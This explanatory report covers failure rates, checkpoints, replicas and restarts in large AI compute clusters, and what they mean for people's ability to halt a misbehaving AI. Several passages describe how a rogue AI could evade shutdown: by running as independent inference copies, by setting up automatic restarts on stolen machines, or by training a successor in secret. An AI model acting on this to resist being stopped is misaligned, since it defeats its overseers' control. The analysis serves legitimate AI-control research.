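# Hardware failure, redundancy and the ability to halt an AI system

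## What it means for a compute system to be fragile, and for people to be able to stop it

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, which are physical facilities that house and run large computer systems (Congressional Research Service, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 2025). Parts of these systems break often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval between failures at 18 minutes for a training job on 100,000 chips at Meta. Some people find this reassuring, because an AI that misbehaved would depend on machines that fail and on people who repair them. Others reply that engineers have worked hard to keep such systems running through breakdowns, and that a system that can do this may also keep running when people try to switch it off.

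### The parts of a large AI system

The calculations run on accelerators, chips that do many simple operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). A server combines several GPUs with ordinary processors, memory and short-range links, and servers sit in racks about the size of a fridge. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does no AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Switches and cables join the racks into a network. Storage systems hold the training data and saved models.

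Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. In a modern AI data center, liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the chips use less than half of a data center's power and cooling uses a good part of the rest. The power comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, and diesel generators are the usual backup. Epoch AI found 238 emergency diesel generators in the plans for one of Anthropic's data centers.

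Those generators are an example of *redundancy*, which is spare capacity that operators keep so that the loss of a part does not stop the system. *Failover* is the automatic transfer of work from a failed part or site to a working one, as when a storm closes one data center and users' requests go to another. FOX 29's *What exactly is an AI data center?* notes that some cloud companies spread applications over separate sites for this purpose.

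Spares help only if they don't fail along with the parts they replace. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a flood that reaches both the main power supply and the backup generators. Shared software is a less visible link between parts. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures at Meta to a single firmware bug that put the drives into read-only mode. A spare drive with the same firmware offers less protection than it seems to, because the same bug could disable it too.

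The remaining piece is the *control plane*, the software that assigns jobs to machines and can start, move or end them. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives the example of launching a rented virtual computer. The control plane finds a physical machine with room, connects the network and storage, and issues the credentials. Once running, the computer belongs to the "data plane", which does the actual work. AWS designs its services so that the data plane keeps running when the control plane fails, a property that AWS's *Static stability* describes. The control plane is therefore the natural place to order a stop, but losing it does not by itself stop the machines.

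### Training and inference

The same kind of hardware does two quite different jobs, and failures affect them differently.

Training produces a model by working through an enormous body of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. A recent run at the frontier takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, according to Ostrovsky. During each step, which lasts about 20 seconds at Meta, every GPU works on its share of the data. The GPUs then exchange their results, and the next step can't start until they finish. Most large training systems therefore need every GPU working at the same time. If one fails, they all stop and go back to the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's state that the run can resume from. A run that saved a checkpoint at 2:00 and failed at 2:10 loses ten minutes of work instead of several weeks.

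Engineers call an unplanned stop of a computing job an *interruption*, whether hardware, software or maintenance caused it. In one Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, faulty GPU memory caused 155 interruptions, software bugs caused 48, and maintenance on the host machines caused 42.

*Mean time between failures*, or MTBF, is the average running time between one failure and the next, for a part or a whole system. A system's MTBF can be much shorter than that of its parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on how GPUs exchange data, cites an estimate for network links that each last five years on average, or about 43,800 hours. With 100,000 GPUs and one such link per GPU, the first failure comes after about 43,800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

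Operators care most about *effective training time*, also called goodput, which is the share of allotted machine time spent on useful work rather than on stalls, restarts or repeated steps. Salpekar and colleagues give a simple example in which a failure comes every 18 minutes and recovery takes 10, leaving 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%.

One remedy is to divide the machines into *replicas*, groups that do the same kind of work, so that any one group can drop out without stopping the whole job. In Meta's newer design, each replica contains thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, its replica goes offline and restarts while the others keep training.

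Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A popular model runs on servers as many separate copies, each handling different requests. The copies are interchangeable and depend little on one another, so users hardly notice when one fails. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters of computers, stops sending requests to a failed copy and starts a new one to restore the number the operator has set.

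Inference also needs much less hardware than training. The sites able to run a given model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to train it, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper. The 18-minute figure describes a single enormous training job, so it may not apply to an AI agent that broke into company networks. Such an agent would most likely be running as inference, perhaps on a small number of machines.

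### Breaking, needing repair, and stopping on command

A compute system may break by itself, need people to repair it, or be one that people can stop on purpose, and it can have any of these properties without the others. People call a system fragile when it has either of the first two, and they tend to assume that they can also stop it on purpose.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery from training failures, separates failures after which a job can resume on the same hardware from those that require someone or something to reset, repair or replace the hardware first. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, a restart on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of a 256-GPU system, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The two systems differ too much for either figure to serve as a general rule, but some failures clearly need no physical repair. Others need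 outside help. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures required a repair by the vendor.

Diagnosis is sometimes the scarce resource. Meta's automation detected and removed many faulty servers without human help, but it worked poorly on silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers and reports no error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted or invalid numbers to just seven machines, and the investigations took people several hours to several days.

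A *halt* is a deliberate stop ordered by people, which lasts until they decide otherwise. An operator might cancel a training run, for example, and the run stays cancelled. If a memory fault stops the run and the software restarts it ten minutes later, that is an interruption, though the machines may look the same during those ten minutes as they would in a halt.

A space probe can run for decades without repairs, yet its controllers can shut it down by radio. The electricity grid needs maintenance crews every day but is extremely hard to switch off on purpose. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. The switches existed, but the public was unwilling to go without power for that long. Critics objected to the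 lost production and the danger to life, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of lights.

### "Can we just unplug it?"

*Can't we just unplug it?* describes a meeting at which officials from Britain's foreign ministry asked Sourbut roughly that question. Part of Sourbut's answer is that software engineers try to remove all single points of failure. The question has since come up in legislatures and the press, and answers differ partly because people mean different things by "it".

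Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that shutting off AI locally is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be close to impossible. In the same article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch shuts off all the machines. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute considers the switch metaphor too simple for such a complex set of connected technologies.

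Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* put it more bluntly in September 2026, reporting that there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful systems run across many machines. Companies are instead building layers of monitoring and shutdown procedures. Axios also quotes President Trump, who was less worried and said there would always be something to stop such systems. *Takeover Not Required*, whose author does not write on behalf of MIRI as a whole, is the most pessimistic. It accepts that people could physically shut the servers down, but calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option because nobody has the authority or trust to make everyone do it in time.

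A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. In mid-September it was still in committee. In Britain, a proposed amendment would have created emergency powers to shut down data centers. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, noted that such an order might stop the work in one building while the rest of a distributed application kept running elsewhere. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the American proposals for leaving unclear who would trigger a shutdown and what would be shut off.

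There are in fact many possible switches. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, describe interventions that range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data center, and from blocking one network address to blocking many. Each has an owner who may not be the company that built the model. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder:

1. The developer or the company deploying the system detects the problem.
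2. The developer or cloud provider cuts network access and revokes credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities compel network companies to disconnect it.
6. Authorities or utilities cut the grid power.

Every way of stopping an AI system can fail. For instance, copies may be running on machines the developer does not control, and backup generators may keep a building powered after it loses its grid connection.

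### The margin argument

The *margin argument* is the claim that the fragility of compute systems limits what a misbehaving AI can do. It has three premises.

- **(M1)** Large compute systems fail often.
- **(M2)** These failures would interrupt a misbehaving AI before it did serious harm.
- **(M3)** Recovery needs people, and those people could refuse.

The research group AI Impacts argues for the dependence behind M3. An advanced AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself, the group says, because people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with much of the know-how in the heads of particular engineers. The AI might learn to do all this first, but it would have to practice, and people would notice it practicing chip manufacture far more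 easily than they would notice it lying. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and that surviving helps it achieve them. It also concerns a period of years, whereas the relevant period for M2 may be hours or days.

Failure logs are evidence about M1 only if they cover systems of different sizes. A log from a system of 100,000 GPUs is not enough to establish how often a system of eight fails.

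M2 compares how long the system runs before it breaks with how long the harm takes. It also depends on what happens after the system breaks. If the software restores the job from a checkpoint, or another replica takes over the same task, the AI may lose very little. The relevant evidence is recovery times and the timelines of real incidents.

M3 contains two claims that need separate support. The first is that recovery takes human work, which can be tested using repair records and estimates of how long a system would last on its spares. The second is that the people concerned would know they had a reason to refuse, but a technician who replaces a broken server in a hall of thousands cannot tell from the server what the model has been doing.

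### The false-comfort argument

The *false-comfort argument* is the claim that this protection is weak, and that defenses against failure also make halting harder. Its steps are these.

- **(F1)** Operators engineer failures away.
- **(F2)** A system that survives the accidental loss of parts also survives attempts to stop it.
- **(F3)** So people's ability to halt the system shrinks.

Under F1, parts can keep breaking as long as the failures no longer stop the work, so F1 conflicts with M2 much more than with M1. Measurements of effective training time before and after an operator adds replicas and spares could support or weaken F1, as could outage records for power, cooling and networks. Faults that automation misses are evidence against it. *MCCL* describes "gray failures", in which a part keeps working but slowly; those caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

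F2 concerns deliberate interventions rather than accidents, and much of the dispute depends on that difference. Kubernetes replaces missing copies of a program up to a number the operator has set. Unplugging one server may therefore not stop the program, but the operator can use Kubernetes to shut down copies by lowering that number. Evidence on F2 has to distinguish between these cases by showing what happens when someone deliberately removes parts, at which level of the system they act, and with whose permission.

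F3 is meant to follow from F1 and F2, but one can also check it directly against records of when someone noticed a problem, when someone gave the order to halt, and when the last copy stopped. The comparison would have to allow for causes of delay other than redundancy, such as a company not wanting to lose a day's revenue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence and the difficulty of detection, along with distributed systems, among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

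## How often large systems fail, and why a small system fails rarely

Meta's published failure records support M1, the margin argument's premise that large compute systems fail often. But the same arithmetic that implies frequent failures among 100,000 GPUs also implies that eight GPUs can run for months without a hardware fault, which makes M2 harder to defend.

### From one part to a whole system

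Take a job that stops as soon as any one of its N parts fails, and let each part have an MTBF of M hours. If a part fails at a constant rate, the chance that it still works after t hours is e<sup>−t/M</sup>, where e is about 2.718. If the parts fail independently of one another, the chance that all N still work is that number multiplied by itself N times, or e<sup>−Nt/M</sup>. A single part with an MTBF of M/N would give exactly the same result, so:

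**MTBF of the system = MTBF of one part ÷ number of parts**

If the parts are of different kinds, one adds up their failure rates and divides 1 by the total.

*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPUs that each fail about once every 80,000 hours, or nine years. A job on 16,000 of them should lose one every 80,000 ÷ 16,000 = 5 hours. The paper gives the figure as three hours, which is closer to what Meta saw on a cluster of that size when it also counted software, network and other faults.

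A constant rate means that a GPU in its third year is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. Independence means that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Neither assumption is quite true. The formula also doesn't apply to a service made up of many separate copies, where one copy can fail while the rest keep running.

### Meta's records at 16,000 and 32,000 GPUs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training stopped 466 times during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of those stops for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

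Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419, or one every 4.8 hours. Multiplying that interval by 16,384 GPUs gives about 79,000 hours between faults for each GPU, almost exactly the figure in the example above.

Despite these failures, the Llama 3 run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. *ReviveMoE* cites a finding that an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, lost 56% of its training time to dealing with failures. With Llama 3, staff had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest. That count covers only getting the job running again. Someone still has to repair or replace the broken GPUs that the software has swapped out.

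By 2026 Meta was running a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and an effective training time of 95–97%. The Llama 3 run, with eight GPUs per server, had about 3.8 interruptions on the same measure, and the causes also differed between the two jobs.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 2026 job, about 32,000 GPUs |
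|---|---|---|
| Main GPU memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Operating system fault | not listed | 39 (5.8%) |
| System reboot | not listed | 38 (5.6%) |
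| Silent data corruption (in 2026, also other numerical errors) | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| Cooling | not listed | 2 (0.3%) |
| Everything else | 62 (14.8%) | 18 (2.7%) |
| **Total** | **419** | **678** |

(The Llama 3 paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.)

Faulty GPUs fell from the leading cause of failures to the fourth because Meta fixed particular faults and became quicker to isolate malfunctioning GPUs. Memory then became the leading cause. Cooling barely appears among the causes, although one cooling failure can affect far more machines than one bad memory chip.

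The list of causes changed quickly. After engineers worked on the top cause, it was no longer the top cause, which is a reason to doubt that any particular weakness will always bring such systems down.

### The same rate at different sizes

At a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 4,000 servers averages 9.2 interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. A job on a single server averages one every 435 days, and its chance of running for 30 days without an interruption is e<sup>−30/435</sup>, or about 93%.

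| GPUs | Servers | Average time between interruptions | Chance of a day without one | Chance of 30 days without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 435 days | 99.8% | 93% |
| 32 | 4 | 109 days | 99.1% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 128 | 3.4 days | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 5.1 hours | 0.9% | practically zero |
| 32,000 | 4,000 | 2.6 hours | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 50 minutes | practically zero | practically zero |

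The last row doesn't agree with the 18-minute figure. A failure every 18 minutes among 12,500 servers would require 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate Meta measured at 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't give the calculation.

The source may be an older Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 11 months of records from two clusters with 24,000 GPUs of an earlier generation. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, and the smaller one had 2.34. At the larger cluster's rate, a job on 12,500 servers would fail every 17.7 minutes.

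The match could be a coincidence. A job on 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, so it might fail more often per server than a job on 32,000. But if Meta carried over the older rate, 18 minutes is probably too pessimistic. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours, but the Llama 3 run averaged 3.1 hours between failures.

The difference matters a good deal to Meta because, if each recovery takes ten minutes, a job that stops every 50 minutes spends 80% of its time training rather than 44%. It matters much less for M1, which is true at either rate.

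### Where the formula goes wrong

Kokolis and colleagues also checked the formula against real jobs. It fitted well for jobs using from 32 GPUs up to about 4,000, the largest size they had.

However, the failure rate on the larger cluster varied over the year between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and bad network links on a handful of servers were the problem in the summer of 2024. Some increases appeared only because Meta had added a new health check, which detected a kind of failure that had probably been happening all along.

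Failures weren't independent either. Some servers, which Kokolis and colleagues call "lemon nodes", failed repeatedly and kept receiving new jobs because they were so often free. The team identified 24 of them on the larger cluster, 1.2% of its servers. Removing such servers cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. If a few bad servers cause so many of the failures, a typical server should fail less often than the average rate suggests, though someone unlucky enough to get a bad one could see far more failures.

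The formula was too optimistic for small jobs. At 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a single server should run for 154 days between failures. Jobs on eight GPUs averaged 47.7 days, which gives about a 53% chance of an uninterrupted month. Kokolis and colleagues attributed the less predictable results for small jobs mostly to researchers' experimental use of the machines, which caused related failures. The 93% figure is therefore best read as an estimate for a sound server running stable software.

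Hardware and other infrastructure failures affect large jobs far more than small ones. On the larger cluster, these failures hit 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time.

### How few machines a trained model needs

Frequent failure is mainly a problem of large synchronized jobs, and above all of training. Running a finished model can take just one server.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a setup guide for a widely used program that runs such models, it can run on one server with eight GPUs. The model takes up roughly 900 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eight Nvidia GB200 chips but not four. The smaller V4 Flash needs only four of a server's eight GPUs, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* includes a way to launch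 it on a DGX Station, an Nvidia workstation with a single GPU.

Some models may need more than one server. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weight model and reported that it ranked third overall on one independent evaluator's tests, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Kimi K3 uses as much memory per parameter as DeepSeek V4 Pro, it needs about 1.5 terabytes. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips have a total of 2.3 terabytes and could hold it, but many eight-GPU servers could not.

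Developers of closed models rarely publish such details. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, gives a general range of several to dozens of GPUs for one copy of a model. At the rate of interruptions per GPU in Meta's training, a copy that needed 32 GPUs would run for more than three months between interruptions.

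Failure rates from training clusters are a reasonable starting point for these estimates. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovery in systems that serve models to users, points out that such systems have the same GPUs and network links as training clusters, so they are exposed to the same faults.

The same failure rate has different effects depending on whether servers work independently or together. Suppose 1,000 servers each run their own copy of a model. About 2.3 of them will have an interruption on a given day, while the rest keep working. If the same servers work together on one synchronized training job, each interruption stops the whole job, about every 10.4 hours. An AI that tried to train a successor in secret would face these stops, so the margin argument has some force in that case. An AI that only wanted to keep running could do so as independent copies, and each failure would interrupt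 only one of them.

### What happens in real inference clusters

Real inference systems break down much more often than the hardware estimates suggest. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues followed one of Nvidia's own clusters for 18 weeks. It had 918 GPUs and ran about 150 copies of various models, most of them on eight GPUs or fewer. They counted 5,762 restarts, or about 46 a day. Each copy therefore restarted once every 3.3 days on average, compared with the once every 435 days that the hardware estimates imply.

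Most of these failures had little to do with broken chips. In 4,443 cases the program running the model failed, but the copy came back on the same GPUs and the monitoring data showed no serious hardware fault. The team confirmed only three episodes that required a GPU reset. In two of them GPUs hung, and the third was a memory error.

The cause of the remaining 1,319 restarts was ambiguous, often because a GPU on the same machine had reported a serious error at some point that week. Hardware almost certainly didn't cause all of them, because the servers would then have been failing at about 40 times the rate in Meta's training job.

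A small system does stop, but usually because of software and usually not for long. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes, and the restarts took up about 0.1% of the cluster's GPU time. No one had to approve them, because the operators had set Kubernetes to restart any program that crashed. An AI running on stolen machines might not have automatic restarts already, but they are an ordinary feature of server software and it could probably set them up.

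M2 is therefore weak for small systems. A crash every three days or so would come too late to prevent harm that takes an afternoon, and a pause of a few minutes would make little difference to a slower campaign.

People still do some of the work of keeping inference running. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied incidents in Microsoft's services for large language models. About 60% were failures of the inference program, and 40% of those were timeouts. Automated monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents, but about 28% required a hotfix, an urgent change to the software. Incidents serious enough to be included in such a study are not typical crashes, so the 28% can't be applied directly to Nvidia's 5,762 restarts. It does suggest that an unattended system would sometimes have a problem that restarting could not fix.

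Some bugs don't cause a crash. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five inference programs, in which more than 35% caused wrong outputs, hangs or other symptoms short of a crash. Software that restarts a program when it crashes may not detect these bugs.

### Faults that do not stop the machine

Hardware can also fail quietly, through silent data corruption. Meta (2025) warned that such errors can harm both training and inference. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that they can also get past the error-correcting codes meant to catch them.

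The usual cause is a defect that shows only under certain conditions, such as heavy load or high temperature. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that some servers were healthy at first and began to fail tests only after use in training.

Known cases of silent corruption are fairly rare. It caused 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, and Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini's training. These counts exclude corruption that nobody noticed. In one case at Meta, the values of 32 neighboring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty server by tracing which machine had held those parameters.

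Ma and colleagues studied what such faults do to a model, using 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. The software made every calculation exactly repeatable, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

On the worst of the faulty servers, nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average, while three servers showed no errors in that test. The error in any single training step was small, at most about 5% of the size of the correct adjustment to the model. Over many steps the models drifted toward different parameters, but their performance in training stayed similar. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, also went normally on most of the faulty servers. On some, the model's error rate suddenly spiked, and in a few cases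 this ruined the model completely.

Simulations have produced similar results. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) modeled permanent defects in Nvidia's H100 chip and injected the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs, with one defect per run. The models tolerated infrequent errors. But even a moderate error rate could make training fail catastrophically if the defect was in certain critical circuits or the chip was using certain number formats.

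Fault detection is improving but still misses many faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a new detector on two small language models. It caught 71% of the injected faults in one model and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught just over 40% of the faults that corrupted only ten numbers.

Silent corruption might disable a misbehaving AI if the AI happened to be running on a bad enough server. But in Meta's 2026 job, only seven servers, about one in 570, caused interruptions through silent corruption. Most of the damage that Ma and colleagues measured was also too slight to make a model noticeably less capable. And since the faulty chip reports no error, the operators would have no particular reason to inspect that machine.

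## How checkpoints, spares and replicas keep a run going

The false-comfort argument begins with F1, the claim that operators engineer failures away. This is hardest in a large synchronized training run, because such a run tolerates no failures by default. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed a single worker process in several designs for training a model on eight GPUs. Without added protection, six configurations stopped completely. The two that kept going use workers that don't have to wait for one another.

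Developers mostly train large language models with designs of the kind that stop, so engineers have to add whatever keeps a run going.

### From a dead GPU to the next training step

Meta needs up to ten minutes to restart a synchronized run on about 98,000 GPUs after a failure. Salpekar and colleagues' timings for the individual steps are rough, because each test occupies an enormous cluster and they could not repeat the tests often enough to average out the noise.

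A person or program has to notice the failure. A crash usually produces an error message within about a minute. A hang is harder to detect, because the healthy GPUs wait for the missing one and the job writes nothing more to its logs until a timeout expires, which can take from 10 minutes to an hour depending on the software. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that also inspects the machines directly every few seconds. It detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds and a dead network card in 30.

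The next task is to find the bad machine. After one GPU stops, tens of thousands of others look equally stuck. Meta's software works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to its end. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures in jobs of a few hundred GPUs, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, is often less precise. If the evidence points to a group of eight machines, it removes all eight, although usually only one or two are faulty, because keeping 9,600 GPUs idle during a longer diagnosis would be more wasteful.

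Silent corruption may leave no evidence of which machine is at fault, so ByteRobust has a test for such cases that runs a small version of the job on different groupings of the machines. Suppose that one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is bad. The software first splits them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the job fails on machines 12 to 15. It then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the job fails on machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 must be the bad one because it is the only machine in both failing groups.

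The job then needs replacement hardware. If Meta returns all the GPUs to its private cloud and asks for a new set, the exchange alone can take five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs ready as "warm" standbys removes most of the wait. ByteDance keeps four standby machines for a job that runs on 1,024 machines, which should be enough 99% of the time if machines fail independently.

Once the replacement machine is in place, the GPUs have to reconnect. In a conventional design, the whole job sets up its connections again, even though only one machine has changed. This takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, so larger jobs, which fail more often, also take longer to recover.

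Finally, every GPU loads its part of the last checkpoint, and the job repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint was saved. The first step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, partly because the software must recompile code and reload data.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure. The *Young–Daly rule*, which Young published in 1974 and Daly later refined, gives the interval between checkpoints that best balances the two.

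Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive it in a few lines. Let C be the time that each checkpoint takes away from training, M the MTBF, T the interval between checkpoints, and R the recovery time. For each failure, the run loses on average:

**lost time = (M ÷ T) × C + T ÷ 2 + R**

The run saves M ÷ T checkpoints between one failure and the next, and each costs C. It also repeats T ÷ 2 of work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. A longer interval means less time spent saving but more work to repeat. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T, which is −MC/T<sup>2</sup> + 1/2, equals zero. That gives:

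**T = √(2 × C × M)**

If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is about 13 minutes when failures happen every 3 hours on average, and about 4 minutes when they happen every 18 minutes.

The simple rule leaves out the recovery time R, which is harmless as long as recovery is short compared with the MTBF. But if recovery takes 10 minutes and the MTBF is 18, the best checkpoint interval depends on whether the MTBF includes recovery time. Saxena and colleagues exclude it, and their corrected formula gives an interval of 5.8 minutes. Daly's refinement, which *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives as √(2C(M + R)) + C if R includes any downtime, leads to the same figure. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) includes recovery time in the MTBF, which leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes for training and gives a best interval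 of 2.8 minutes. At an MTBF of 3 hours, the two approaches give 14.3 and 13.0 minutes, both close to the simple rule's result.

A second failure may also happen during recovery. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of one every 18 minutes, this would happen in 1 − e<sup>−10/18</sup>, or 43%, of ten-minute recoveries. Changing the checkpoint interval doesn't shorten the recovery itself, so when failures are this frequent, an operator has to recover faster or stop fewer GPUs at each failure.

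On a smaller system, the exact interval between checkpoints hardly matters. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster with 504 GPUs in 63 servers, which trained a model with 102 billion parameters. For most of the period, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds and the run failed about every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved a checkpoint only every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Saving and repeated work took up 2.2% of their training time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval.

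Checkpoints also delay training much less than they used to. ByteRobust copies the model's state into the ordinary memory of the server holding it and of another server, mostly when the network would otherwise be idle. On 16,384 GPUs, training paused for only 0.02 seconds per checkpoint. With that pause and an MTBF of 3 hours, the Young–Daly rule puts the best interval between checkpoints at 21 seconds, about the length of one training step at Meta. ByteRobust can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1%.

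This nearly eliminates repeated work if the saved copy is uncorrupted. If a fault goes unnoticed for a while, the newest checkpoint may contain the error, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint.

### Stopping one replica instead of the whole run

Meta's newer design, fault-tolerant HSDP, limits how much of the run has to stop. HSDP divides a model and its training data among GPUs. For a test in four data center buildings, Meta split about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 each. Every replica holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. At the end of each step, the replicas add up their *gradients* (the adjustments to the model that each has calculated) and all apply the same total.

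When a GPU fails, the other eleven replicas wait up to 60 seconds for its replica, then leave it out of the sum and continue without it until it has restarted.

Rejoining is difficult because the other replicas have kept training. Suppose they are about to train step 100. While they do, the returning replica copies the model from them as it stood after step 99. It has done no training on step 100, so it sends a gradient of zero, which doesn't change the total. All twelve replicas apply that total, so they have the same model when step 101 begins. The healthy replicas don't have to pause as long as the copying takes less time than a training step.

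Salpekar and colleagues report that this cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. They calculated the 80% rather than measuring it. They assume that in every 18 minutes the run trains at full strength for 8 minutes, stops for 3, and continues with 11 of its 12 replicas for the other 7, which gives (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%.

Meta measured the length of the stall in one short test, in which it killed a replica. The run stopped for about 3 minutes when the replica failed and about 100 seconds more when it rejoined, nearly 5 minutes in total. The engineers traced about 90 seconds of this to a bug and to software that smooths out sudden changes in power use. They found a remedy for each but hadn't repeated the test. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives about 72%.

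The 18-minute interval may also be too pessimistic. If the true figure is nearer 50 minutes, synchronized training already reaches 80%, and replicas with a three-minute stall would raise that to about 93%. The improvement is worthwhile either way, but it could be much smaller than in the headline figures.

Replicas also have drawbacks. One failed GPU stops all 8,192 in its replica for about ten minutes. Smaller replicas would reduce that loss, but each one needs enough memory for the whole model, and Meta has settled on 10 to 20 of them. The amount of data in each step also varies as replicas drop out and return, which might harm the finished model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with models that use three billion parameters at a time. Training was slightly less steady, but the final results looked the same. Meta couldn't afford to repeat the comparison at full size.

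### Training without waiting for everyone

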